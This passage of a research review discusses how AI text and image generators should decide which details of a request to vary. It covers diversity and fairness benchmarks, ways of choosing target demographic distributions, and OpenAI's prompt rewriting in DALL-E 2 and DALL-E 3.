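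The last three columns below show the average number of meaningfully different answers out of five for one model, Claude 4 Sonnet. "Sampling" means sending the model the same request five times. "Generic" means following up with "Can you generate a different response?", and "Specific" means using the instruction for the category.

| Category | Example | What should differ | Sampling | Generic | Specific |
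|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Who first isolated cardiolipin? | Nothing but wording | 1.28 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| Many correct answers | Name a Harry Potter book | The answer | 1.19 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe die | The option | 2.14 | 4.93 | 5.00 |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method | 1.04 | 1.38 | 2.49 |
| Problem with many solutions | Design a comfortable, low-energy room | The solution or method | 1.40 | 4.02 | 4.94 |
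| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective | 1.13 | 1.57 | 3.13 |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | The creative elements | 1.47 | 2.98 | 4.62 |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The viewpoint | 1.25 | 2.98 | 4.11 |

The first row shows a text version of the error behind the images of racially diverse soldiers of 1943. A generic instruction to be varied makes the model change answers that should have stayed the same. With the specific instruction, the answers stay consistent in that row and vary in the others. The full experiment covered 344 prompts and five models, and the pattern was similar for the three commercial models.

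However, part of the gain arises because the method's instructions match the criteria used to score it. The instruction for creative writing is to change the tone, genre and structure, and the language models that judge the results count two responses as different when any of these differ.

A small study with 22 people gives some reason to trust the marking scheme. Eleven of them judged whether pairs of GPT-4o responses were meaningfully different, with no further guidance, and the other eleven judged the same 105 pairs using the definition for each category. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90, so people seem to draw roughly these distinctions without being taught them. Model judges that used the definitions correlated with the unguided group at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for a count of differing words. However, each category had only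 15 pairs, and the study dropped the maths problems because several annotators couldn't follow them. The unguided annotators also agreed least on creative writing, where variety matters most (74%, compared with 99% on questions with one answer).

Interviews in *Beyond One Output* (2026) support this. Language model users who wanted consistency did not mean identical outputs. One, who was building a panel of simulated scientific experts, asked why anyone would make several experts if they all gave the same advice.

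Answers in the first row can be the same and still be wrong. One of the test questions asks which project won the 2014 ACM Software System Award, a computing prize. Two sampled answers were Apache Hadoop and Eclipse, but the correct answer is Mach. Instructing the model to keep its answer the same would have given the user one wrong answer five times and removed a useful sign that the model was guessing. Jain and colleagues checked accuracy separately and found that their method often maintained and sometimes improved it.

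The classification step can also fail. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini put 82% to 86% of the prompts in the right category, but two small open-weight models scored only 56% and 46%. For one of these, Llama 3.1 8B, the specific instruction reduced variety on questions with many correct answers, from 4.94 to 4.25 out of five. This is consistent with the model misclassifying some of them as questions with a single answer.

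### A trade-off that partly comes from the measures

Many researchers report that the quality of text falls as its diversity rises. Jain and colleagues found a large trade-off in GPT-4o's responses when they measured diversity by vocabulary and quality with a reward model, a model trained to predict human preferences. The trade-off nearly disappeared when they instead counted meaningfully different answers and graded quality with a checklist written for each prompt.

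Some individual scores show why. When GPT-4o was asked to pick a number between 1 and 100, the reward model gave 0.35 to the answer 42 and −0.25 to the answer 6, though neither is a better random choice. By this measure, a system that produced a proper spread of numbers would score lower on quality than one that always picked 42.

The checklist has the opposite weakness. Any response that meets every criterion gets the top score of 5, whether it is good or brilliant, so the scores could fail to reflect a loss of brilliance caused by more variety. The trade-off also remained more noticeable in the open-weight models, which Jain and colleagues attribute partly to misclassified tasks. Task-blind measures clearly exaggerate the conflict, but the evidence doesn't show that variety can be increased without reducing quality.

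### Questions of fact and questions of treatment

Requests about social groups need a further distinction. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, separate descriptive questions ("Which group is overrepresented in this occupation?") from normative ones ("Who should get the job?"), much as Huang and colleagues separated objective from subjective queries. They set aside a third type, which they call correlation, such as asking a model to complete "The woman worked as...", where nothing indicates whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. A prompt such as "a doctor" doesn't indicate this either, so the target distribution has to specify it.

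Some differences in how a model treats groups are correct. The US military draft applies only to men. A synagogue hiring a director may restrict its search to Reform Jews, and a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Wang and colleagues therefore objected to the common assumption that any difference in treatment is a bias. Of 37 earlier fairness tests they reviewed, 32 made that assumption.

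Their own test has 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets of 2,000, four descriptive and four normative. In half of each set the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Two scores summarise the results:

- Difference awareness is the share of the first half in which the model picks the right group.
- Contextual awareness takes those correct picks, adds every case in the second half where the model wrongly singled out a group, and gives the correct picks as a share of the total.

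A model that always answered "no difference" would score 0 on difference awareness. A model that always singled out a group, and chose the right one whenever there was one, would score a perfect 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness. Together, the two scores therefore resemble a test for under- and over-diversification, but neither is very useful alone.

Two of the ten models in the study, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o, had nearly perfect scores of 0.95 or above on popular fairness tests but seldom reached 0.75 on the new questions. More capable models had higher contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would switch to answering that neither gender was. A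 blanket instruction to be fair can thus make a model give false answers, much as a blanket instruction to be diverse led to historically inaccurate images of the Founding Fathers.

The scores should be read with some caution. The legal set contains 66 distinct scenarios, each reworded about 15 times, and much of the material is specific to the United States. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tested Qwen3 30B on three of the sets with 22 variations of the prompt, and the model's difference awareness score on the legal questions ranged from 0.44 to 0.55. The normative sets also assume contestable values, including support for affirmative action, and Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the sets that match their own values.

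*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) suggests another explanation for the low scores, which is that models may be able to recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier answer. In the paper's method, the model first labels the situation as calling for equal or different treatment, then answers with that label in view. Across four normative sets and ten models, this method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations.

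Further checks by Zhang and colleagues make the result less impressive. Half the situations in each set call for different treatment, but Llama 3 8B labeled at least 98.9% of them "different" in all four sets. In nine of the ten models, the labels were more lopsided, on average, than an 80 to 20 split. A model that labels nearly everything "different" will gain on a score that counts only the cases where difference is right. On two of the four sets, giving the models the correct labels, or even the reversed ones, barely changed their final answers. Separating the reading step from the output step still makes sense, if only because it exposed these errors. But a builder has to test the reading step on both kinds of case and check that the output follows it.

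Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) test the distinction between fact and treatment most directly in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*. In each of their 697 scenarios, they describe two equally qualified people and ask a model either who is likely to be chosen or who should be. In one scenario, two candidates of different races compete for an interview as a field technician. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the white candidate would get it, citing documented discrimination, but chose the other candidate when asked who should. GPT-5.5 favored neither candidate on either question.

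The main score is how much more often a model treats the pair equally when asked what should happen than when asked what is likely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.55 and Opus 4.6 +0.52. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14, or about zero when the prompt didn't include an instruction to select one person. The score measures whether a model answers the two questions differently, but not whether its predictions are true. Removing a single trigger word could shift a model's average by up to 0.46. Still, the gap between models is large, and a developer can't assume that a language model used to interpret prompts will detect whether the user wants a description or a decision.

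### Hard cases

When a prompt asks for a picture of a female pope, the explicit request overrides the institutional rule that popes are men, so the picture should show a woman. The rest of what "pope" implies, such as the white cassock, still holds. Users can choose what a picture shows, but a text model asked "Who was the first female pope?" is being asked about history, and the question has a false premise. A faithful answer would explain that there is no record of a female pope, and perhaps mention the medieval legend of Pope Joan.

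**Recasting in fiction.** The musical *Hamilton* cast mostly non-white actors as the American founders. If a user asks for a scene in that style, the historical record still fixes who the characters are, but no longer what the performers look like. Casting is a normative question, and a choice can be objectionable even if no historical fact rules it out. Wang and colleagues mention that Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch, a white British actor, for the part of the last emperor of China. The objection is that Asian roles have long been given to white actors, and a system that only checked historical facts would miss it.

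A request for a future US president fixes two details, because the Constitution requires a president to be at least 35 and a natural-born citizen. It leaves gender and ethnicity open, regardless of who has held the office so far. A request for "a president of the United States", with no date, is ambiguous. Friedrich and colleagues treat it as male in their test set, which is defensible for a history book but wrong for a story set in 2060.

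**Disputed history.** Cleopatra's father came from a Macedonian Greek dynasty, but nobody knows for certain who her mother was. Her appearance is therefore partly open, and pictures of her can reasonably vary within what the evidence allows. Jain and colleagues set the same limit in their instruction for encyclopedia questions, which calls for different perspectives, each grounded in credible references. Text handles such cases better because a single answer can explain the disagreement, while a single picture can show only one reading.

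**Small minorities.** Friedrich and colleagues assign a single race to "suffragette", "samurai" and "Roman legionary", and a single gender to "witch". They acknowledge that these labels are simplifications for testing, and there were exceptions. Sophia Duleep Singh, the daughter of an Indian maharaja, was a prominent British suffragette. The legions recruited in North Africa, and European courts convicted men of witchcraft as well as women. As with the mostly male profession discussed earlier, these details are open but their target distributions are uneven. Treating them as fixed would exclude real people, but varying them as freely as the details of "a farmer" would misrepresent the past.

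### A rule for doubtful cases

Some prompts are still ambiguous. "A soldier in a trench" may mean the First World War, when nearly all the soldiers in the trenches were men, or it may mean a present-day army that includes women. The system has to choose without knowing which is meant, and it can do so by weighing how likely each possible mistake is and how serious it would be.

Let p be the chance that the request fixes the detail. Let Cf be the cost of wrongful variation, meaning that the system varies a fixed detail, and Cu the cost of wrongful sameness, meaning that it fails to vary an open one. Varying the detail is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × Cf. Keeping it the same is a mistake with probability 1 − p, which gives (1 − p) × Cu. Varying is the better choice when

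p × Cf < (1 − p) × Cu

which rearranges to

p < Cu / (Cu + Cf)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the system should vary a detail whenever the probability that it is fixed is below 1/2. If varying a fixed detail is five times as bad as failing to vary an open one, the threshold falls to 1/6, or about 17%. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1/11. These ratios are illustrative, and people will disagree about the real ones, which depend partly on who sets them.

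Suppose p is 40% for the soldier in the trench. The system should vary the gender if the two possible mistakes are equally bad, but not if wrongly varying it is five times as bad as wrongly fixing it. For the knight in the earlier example, where 70% of users wanted an illustration for a history lesson, the system should keep him a man in both cases. For "a farmer", p is close to zero, so the system should vary the gender under any plausible weighting of the two mistakes.

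Under this rule, whether a system should vary a detail also depends on how accurately it reads the prompt. If a language model is right about 85% of the details it marks as open, p is 15% for those details, just under the threshold of 1/6, so the system can vary them. If the model were right only half the time, its "open" labels would not justify variation at that threshold. Developers would have to estimate this accuracy from prompts labelled by hand, because a model can give the same label five times in a row and be wrong each time.

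The costs are harder to estimate than p. A wrong picture of a historical figure harms one user immediately, while wrongful sameness does very little damage in any single picture but builds up over millions of them. Cu should therefore be an average over all requests of that type, because it will look like zero if each request is judged separately.

The rule is also all-or-nothing, because it assumes that each cost grows in proportion to how much the system varies or fails to vary. That may not hold, since excluding a group entirely could be much worse than showing too few of its members. Suppose the cost of sameness is Cu × (1 − v)², where v is the amount of variation, from 0 for none to 1 for the full target mixture. With p at 20% and a cost ratio of five to one, p is above the threshold, so the simple rule is not to vary at all, at an expected cost of 0.8 Cu. But some variation lowers the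 expected cost, which reaches a minimum of about 0.69 Cu at v = 0.375.

Near the threshold, both choices carry a high expected loss. With a five-to-one ratio and p at exactly 1/6, that loss is about 0.83 Cu for either choice, so asking the user is worthwhile if the interruption is a smaller loss. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) studies systems that decide whether to ask the user another question before making an image. When the questions end, the model's instructions are to fill any important gap with "the most likely choice". That is a sensible guess for one user, but applied to every user who asks for a doctor, it produces the same doctor each time.

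## Choosing how the open details should vary

A request for "an engineer" leaves the engineer's gender open, so a system that answers it many times will produce some mixture of men and women. Somebody has to choose that mixture or accept the model's default. The main choices are equal shares, one country's statistics, world statistics and a target set by the user.

These can be far apart. Gupta and Brown (*Newer Is Not Fairer*, 2026) generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of the image model Stable Diffusion and compared the share of women in them with US labour statistics. The table gives the percentage of women for four of the prompts. The ranges in the last column cover the four versions.

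| Prompt | Equal shares | US workforce | Model default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 50 | 16 | 3–4 |
| Scientist | 50 | 48 | 1–18 |
| Cleaner | 50 | 29, 46 or 89 | 8–20 |
| Teacher | 50 | 74 | 17–55 |

### Arguments for and against each target

Equal shares need no data, and they give small groups a good chance of appearing even in a set of four pictures. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, call them perhaps the most intuitive target. They also make sense where matching the available statistics would do harm. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, aim for equal shares of skin tones for the prompt "a person suspected of a crime", because US arrest records partly reflect patterns of policing.

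One objection to equal shares is that they may lead people to think half of all engineers are women, which is false. Equal shares also depend on how people are divided into groups. AlDahoul and colleagues took a dataset with seven racial categories and merged East Asian and Southeast Asian into one. Asian people get 17% of the pictures with six groups, but would get 29% with the original seven. A supporter can answer that someone who wants a picture of one engineer isn't asking for a statistic, and that every target for race needs a list of groups.

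National statistics give the developer a figure that anyone can check. Matching them would also make current models less stereotyped, since the share of women in images from the four versions of Stable Diffusion was on average 20 to 31 percentage points below the US workforce figures. But it is hard to decide what to count. The 48% for scientists combines physicists (about 20% women), biologists (about 50%) and psychologists (about 75%), and the user may have only one of these in mind. For "cleaner", the figure is 29% if the word means a janitor and 89% if it means a maid or housekeeper. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46% and note that the models showed too few women even by the janitor figure. That is enough to criticise the default, but a developer still has to choose which figure to match.

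The developer also has to choose which country's statistics to match. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for "person" in the main local language of 52 countries. Men made up about 90% of the results in Hungary and Turkey but about half in Iceland and Finland, and their share tended to be higher where gender inequality was greater. An image generator that matched each user's national statistics could give people in more unequal countries more unequal pictures.

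Using world statistics treats all users alike, which suits a product that people use everywhere. But countries count occupations and ethnic groups differently, so good worldwide figures are hard to find. Also, hardly any real hospital has the world's mix of doctors. A system can reduce this second problem by choosing a country for each picture and making the other details fit it. The set would then include a clinic in Lagos and a clinic in Osaka, each with plausible staff.

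Leaving the default alone appeals to people who don't want a company to engineer the result. It also avoids the errors of the Gemini episode, because the system adds nothing to the request. But the default isn't neutral. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 images from four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image skewed towards women and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 towards men, while more than 96% of the people in each model's images were white. The default also depends on how the prompt is worded. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew a man in 82.1% of images when the prompt named an occupation and in 65.7% when it described the role instead.

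A default also doesn't simply copy the training data. AlDahoul and colleagues asked a version of Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a person" 10,000 times, and 65% of the people were men and 47% were White. In a sample of faces from the model's training data, men and women were equally common and 63% of the people were White. The best argument for the default is therefore practical. It takes little effort, and it does no harm for details that hardly anyone cares about, such as the colour of a doctor's pen.

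A user who knows what the pictures are for can often choose a better mix than any general rule would produce. A careers adviser might want half the engineers to be women, while a sociology lecturer might want 16%. However, many users won't want to set percentages, and the choices of those who do also affect viewers who had no say. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that somebody could use their system to exclude a group. User control therefore still needs a default for people who express no preference, and perhaps limits, though it is unclear who has the authority to set them.

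### Accuracy and stereotypes

People who want pictures to match present statistics can argue that this is accurate, and that showing groups in equal numbers hides a gap people ought to notice. Their opponents can argue that the statistics partly result from past discrimination, and that repeating them in pictures leads viewers to expect the same proportions in future. Both may be right, because a set of pictures can be accurate and still help to preserve the pattern it shows. Experiments are needed to determine how strongly pictures influence viewers.

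Vlasceanu and Amodio showed 130 Americans image search results for four professions that few of them knew, including "peruker" (a wigmaker). The people pictured were 90% men for some professions and 50% men for others. Before seeing the results, participants mostly guessed that a member of the profession would be a man. Afterwards, they guessed "woman" 58% of the time for professions with balanced results and 31% of the time for professions with mostly male results. They were also more likely to choose the woman from a pair of job candidates after seeing balanced results.

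The mostly male results barely changed participants' initial guesses. This better supports the claim that skewed pictures preserve an existing assumption than the claim that they create one. However, in a follow-up experiment with 137 people, mostly male results did make the guesses more male. The effects may be smaller for familiar jobs, because these participants had almost no other information to base their guesses on.

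AlDahoul and colleagues tested better-known jobs. Each participant saw six generated pictures, then estimated a real US percentage, such as the share of accountants who are men. Compared with seeing no pictures, sets showing only men raised estimates of the male share, and sets with three men and three women lowered them. For race, sets with one person from each of six groups lowered estimates of the White share, but sets of only White people had no significant effect. Telling participants that the pictures came from an AI system or from an artist made no significant difference.

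AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower estimates as a reduction in bias, but the participants were estimating a real quantity, so a lower answer may be less accurate. A set in which one person in six is White could lower estimates whether they started too high or too low.

The experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* used the default output of a real model, Stable Diffusion. The model depicted 85% of financial managers as White men, although men of all races hold only 44.3% of these jobs in the United States. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, and at first they picked the White man about 32% of the time. They picked him more often after seeing the generated pictures, while the choices of people who saw abstract patterns instead did not change.

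None of these three experiments compared pictures that matched the real shares with pictures that showed equal ones, which is the comparison needed to address the dispute. They also mostly measured answers within a single session. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence of longer effects in *Online images amplify gender bias*. They asked 423 Americans to look up occupations on Google. Those who searched for images formed stronger gender associations than those who searched for text, and the effect seemed to last for days, according to The Independent's *Pictures on the internet show dramatic gender bias, study finds*. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites an earlier finding by Kay that image results can shift people's estimates of gender shares in occupations by about 7%.

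The choice between matching workforce statistics and showing equal numbers of men and women matters more for some jobs than others. For scientists, the statistical target is 48% women and the equal one is 50%, and either would be a large change from a default of at most 18%. For engineers, the targets are 16% and 50%, so the developer has to decide what the pictures are for. Matching the statistics seems right when the user wants a description, such as "the typical staff of a US engineering firm". When the user wants a character for a story or a poster, there is little reason to reproduce the workforce, and something closer to equal shares seems better.

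Setting shares for gender and ethnicity leaves other open details at their defaults, which can also affect viewers. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) studied attractiveness, which their prompts never mentioned. Human raters found faces from all 23 generators in the study more attractive than photographs of real people. In a hiring simulation with 570 participants, those who had seen especially attractive generated faces rated real candidates lower and advanced fewer of them to interview, while retouched photographs had no such effect.

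A set of images could show each group in equal numbers and still make one group look better than another. In every generator, faces from prompts for White people scored higher than faces from prompts for Black people on both of the study's main automated measures.

### From a target to a set of pictures

Nizam and Davis built a system that makes the target explicit, so that people can inspect it and argue about it. It works in five steps:

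1. The user chooses a scope or goal, such as US statistics, world statistics, equal shares or percentages of their own.
2. A language model identifies the subject of the prompt and returns a list of groups, their percentages, its sources and a confidence score between 0 and 1. For something like "a happy person", where no population statistics exist, it has to return a score of 0 and no percentages.
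3. If the confidence is too low, the system switches to a fallback target. By default this is equal shares of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a classification from dermatology.
4. The system divides the number of pictures among the groups and writes a prompt for each, such as "a doctor who is Asian".
5. After an image model has drawn the pictures, software measures the skin tones so that an auditor can compare the results with the target. The system also keeps a record of the target, the sources and the confidence score.

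In the paper's example for "a doctor", the language model returns four groups with a confidence of 0.82. For 20 pictures, the system multiplies each group's share by 20 and rounds to the nearest whole number.

| Group | Target | Share of 20 | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 55.2% | 11.04 | 11 |
| Asian | 19.7% | 3.94 | 4 |
| Black | 5.8% | 1.16 | 1 |
| Other | 19.3% | 3.86 | 4 |

The same method can produce a compromise between statistics and equality. Nizam and Davis define an "intermediate" target that averages the returned percentages with equal shares. For the doctors, this gives 40.1% White, 22.35% Asian, 15.4% Black and 22.15% other. For a set of 20 pictures, simple rounding gives 8, 4, 3 and 4, which is one short. The system gives the extra picture to the group with the largest remaining fraction, which brings the number of Asian doctors to 5.

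The main experiment used 30 occupation prompts and six other descriptions, such as "a smiling person" and "someone struggling financially". It tested one image model, Realistic Vision, on all 36 prompts and three others (SDXL Turbo, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 2) on only the occupations. For each occupation, Realistic Vision made 50 pictures from the original prompt and 50 for each of three targets: equal shares, the intermediate mixture, and an extreme target that assigned most pictures to one group.

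With the original prompts, fewer than 2% of the people in high-status jobs such as doctor and judge had dark skin, compared with more than 48% in low-status jobs such as janitor. When the system aimed for equal shares, the share of people with dark skin in high-status jobs rose to 30%. Nizam and Davis also calculated an error score by squaring the difference between the actual and target shares for light, medium and dark skin, then adding the three results. A perfect match scores 0, and a set with only one skin tone scores 0.67.

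| Model | Error with original prompts | Error with equal-shares target |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.147 | 0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

The error fell for every model, but the exact sizes of the drops are less certain. For Realistic Vision's high-status jobs, the paper gives a starting error of 0.179, while its percentages for light and dark skin imply at least 0.227. The error ended at 0.023, so the improvement is large by either figure.

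Nizam and Davis also ran three earlier methods on the same 30 occupations with Realistic Vision. Fair Diffusion had an average error of 0.086 and did better than their own system on medium-status jobs. EntiGen and ITI-GEN had errors of 0.378 and 0.335, which put them further from equal shares than the original prompts. Nizam and Davis suggest this is because image models respond strongly to descriptions of dark skin and weakly to descriptions of light skin. Captions rarely mention light skin, so the models have had less chance to learn what those descriptions mean.

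The experiment provides little evidence of how well the system would match actual statistics. None of the three tested targets used the returned percentages unchanged, so the doctor example wasn't part of the test. The audit couldn't have checked that example anyway, because its target lists racial groups and the software measures skin tone, which doesn't reveal a person's race. The category "Other", though usable in a government table, is also a poor instruction to an image model. And since the confidence score comes from the same language model as the percentages, wrong percentages can still get a high score. It is worth recording the sources so that a person can check them.

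### Small sets

A good target doesn't guarantee that any particular user will see variety. Suppose the target is half men and half women, and the system chooses each doctor's gender independently. The chance that four pictures all show men is (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%, and the chance that they all show women is the same, so 12.5% of users will get four doctors of the same gender. With two pictures the figure is 50%, and with eight it is about 0.8%.

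Planned allocation avoids this by fixing the numbers in advance. The system assigns two pictures to women and two to men, then shuffles the order. Each position still has a 50% chance of showing a woman, but every user now sees both women and men.

Rounding causes a different problem when sets of pictures are small. For four pictures, the doctor target is 2.21 White, 0.79 Asian, 0.23 Black and 0.77 other, which rounds to 2, 1, 0 and 1. If every user gets four pictures, nobody will ever see a Black doctor, even though the target share is 5.8%. Nizam and Davis generated 50 pictures for each target, so the problem hardly arose for them, but it would arise constantly in a product that shows four at a time.

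The solution is to round at random, so that 23% of the sets include a Black doctor. One way is to lay the four unrounded numbers end to end as segments of a line of length 4. The system picks a random starting point between 0 and 1, then marks three more points, each 1 further along the line. It takes one picture from the group whose segment contains each point. Every set then has four pictures, and every group gets its correct share on average.

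Planning each detail separately can also go wrong. Four pictures could be evenly split by gender and by race, yet show two Black women and two white men. To prevent this, the system has to plan combinations of details. AlDahoul and colleagues did this by choosing among 12 pairings of race and gender, but the number of combinations grows quickly as a developer adds age, body type and setting.

### When the user sees only one picture

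If one user gets a male doctor and the next gets a female one, neither user sees the variety. Planned allocation can still help someone who makes several requests, because the system can keep track of what it has already drawn and choose something different. It shouldn't do this when the user is illustrating a story about one particular doctor, because the earlier picture has already established what that doctor looks like.

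The simplest remedy is to show several pictures, which is the "ambiguity in, diversity out" approach of Hutchinson and colleagues. It suits people who are looking for ideas or want to choose between versions. It takes more computing time, and the developer still has to decide which possibilities the set should represent, because four pictures can't cover every possible doctor. Hutchinson and colleagues leave that question open.

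Their alternative, "ambiguity in, ambiguity out", can work with a single picture. They argue that, other things being equal, a picture is better if it fits exactly the situations that the description fits. Blurring the background, for example, can leave the setting as vague as it is in the description. The two approaches also work well together. A system asked for "a boss" could offer several different faces alongside a stick figure.

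However, a vague picture is little use to someone who wants a portrait. Viewers may also fill in what the picture leaves out. Before seeing any pictures, Vlasceanu and Amodio's participants mostly guessed that members of an unfamiliar profession were men. Many people might therefore assume that a boss seen from behind is a man too.

Asking the user first is better when the answer would change the picture a great deal. For "a knight", asking whether the picture is for a history lesson or a game would settle whether the knight's gender is fixed. But the system can't ask about every open detail, and some users won't have a preference. If a user skips a question about a detail such as gender, the system should sample from a target distribution instead of filling in the most likely answer.

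Users may also find it easier to say what they want after seeing some pictures. The system in *T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts by showing the user an ordinary set of pictures. The user then types what should vary, such as "dog breeds", and a trained language model writes a different prompt for each new picture. The user can accept the results or ask for another change.

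People wanted different details to vary, even for the same prompt. For "people sitting at a table with laptops and books", one person asked for different laptops and camera angles, another wanted the people in the images to be doing different things, and a third wanted the ethnicity of the people in the images to vary. A developer who had prepared a target only for ethnicity would have helped just one of the three.

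Khanuja and colleagues tested the system on 405 requests from 58 people. Across four image models, it produced on average 2.3 times as much variation in the requested feature as ordinary sampling, as measured by an automatic score, while the match to the original prompt fell by less than 2%. Human raters judged its sets more varied than those from the comparison methods in 64% to 96% of cases. The system was less reliable at changing camera angles, which prompts didn't control well in the image models. Users also aren't asked for proportions, so when someone types "people's ethnicity", the system decides the share of each group.

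Michelessa, Hurter and colleagues (2025), in *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation*, let users set the shares as well. In their example, a user generates ten pictures of a doctor and notices that most are old white men. The user adds "Ethnicity" as a feature, a language model suggests groups, and a bar chart shows that over 80% of the doctors are Caucasian. The user can then add a missing group, drag the bars to new percentages or press a button to make them equal, and generate the pictures again.

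People didn't always want equal shares. Three of the eight people in an early trial deliberately gave a small share to options they disliked, so they could compare them with their favourites. In the main study, 20 participants produced more varied pictures with the tool than by rewriting prompts themselves. The average score was 0.65 with the tool and 0.45 with rewriting, on a measure of how widely the pictures spread from their average.

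The tool draws each label at random instead of fixing how many pictures get each one, so a label with a small share may not appear at all. If a user sets a label to 10% and asks for ten pictures, there is a 35% chance that none of them will show it. The bar chart can also be wrong. It showed one participant that most of her frogs were green when they weren't, and she suspected that the software was reacting to the grass.

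Participants spent an average of 10.2 minutes with the tool, compared with 6.3 minutes when they could only rewrite prompts. Michelessa and colleagues interpret the extra time as engagement, which is reasonable for designers exploring ideas. But someone who needs one picture of a doctor for a slide is unlikely to spend ten minutes adjusting bar charts, and will get whatever mixture the developer chose.

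## Adding variety without overriding the request

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) sorts the existing methods for producing a chosen target distribution by where they act. A developer can change the words of the prompt, the numerical form of those words, the steps that turn noise into a picture, or the model itself. Each change can apply to every prompt, or only after the system checks what the prompt fixes. A system without the check is simpler to build, but it would vary gender even when the prompt fixes it, as a request for a picture of a pope does.

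### Added words in DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3

Changing the prompt's wording is the easiest method because it needs no access to the image model's internals. According to ForkLog, OpenAI announced such a change to DALL-E 2 on 18 July 2022. In *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the company wrote that the technique applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it. OpenAI gave no figure for how often the technique changed something the user had wanted.

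OpenAI did not explain the technique at first, but users soon found evidence of how it worked. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". A similar request for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". Apparently, the system had added a word to the end of the prompt, and the image model had drawn that word on the sign. An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed to New Scientist that the system added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, "with weights based on the world's population" (*AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts*, 2022).

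This was a random draw from world statistics, with a simple check of the context. How well the check worked would depend on what the system counted as specifying gender. "A pope" doesn't mention gender, so if the system looked only for explicit words, about half the popes it generated would have been women. The spokesperson said the rule covered generic people but didn't say how the system recognised them.

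OpenAI used a language model, ChatGPT, to add variety to the images from DALL-E 3, released in October 2023. ChatGPT rewrote each request into a longer description before the image model received it. In an early trial, the people in the images had been mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to describe more diverse people. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the system changed a prompt only if it was "ungrounded", meaning it lacked specific descriptions.

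OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting a prompt could change its meaning or go against the user's preferences. Early versions sometimes changed details the user had given, added people to scenes, or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. OpenAI also tried having a second language model, a specially trained GPT-3.5, revise the prompt again. On an internal test of whether the system behaved as intended, the tuned instructions alone scored 64.0, and adding the second model raised the score to 77.1. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other, but the gap is large. OpenAI launched the version without the second model, citing speed, performance and user experience.

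A description of one person can also affect another. In one of OpenAI's examples, a woman plays the violin beside a man playing the guitar. When the prompt described the man as Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, though her race wasn't specified. When it described him as African, her appearance did not change in the same way. A rewriter that specifies race for only some of the people may therefore unintentionally change how the others look.

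Specifying everyone separately causes a different problem. For *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) sent DALL-E 3 the prompt "a family" in January 2025. The rewritten prompt described a picnic with an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. Such a family could exist, so the picture would not contradict the original prompt. But if the rewriter did this every time, most families whose members look related would disappear from the results. Distributional diversity requires variety between pictures rather than within each one.

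### The cost in historical accuracy

Wan and colleagues were the first to systematically measure how adding words to a prompt to increase diversity affects historical accuracy. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, contains 756 groups of people who took part in historical events, 600 for testing race and 156 for testing gender. To build it, they had GPT-4o propose events from different periods and cultures, along with the types of people involved. They then searched Wikipedia for evidence about each group and had GPT-4o use it to label which races or genders were present and which was most common. Two people checked 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

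For each group, an image model had to draw the faces of representative members. Software then sorted the faces into two genders and seven racial groups. Suppose everyone in the historical group was White, but the picture shows mostly White people with a few Black and East Asian people. The main scores would be:

- Dominant accuracy checks the most common group, which is correct here, so the score is 100%.
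- Involved accuracy checks whether the picture is right to include or omit each of the seven groups. It is right about White people and the four groups it omits, which gives 5/7, or 71%.
- Diversity divergence is the number of extra groups as a share of all seven, which is 2/7, or 29%. A picture with too few groups would have a negative score.

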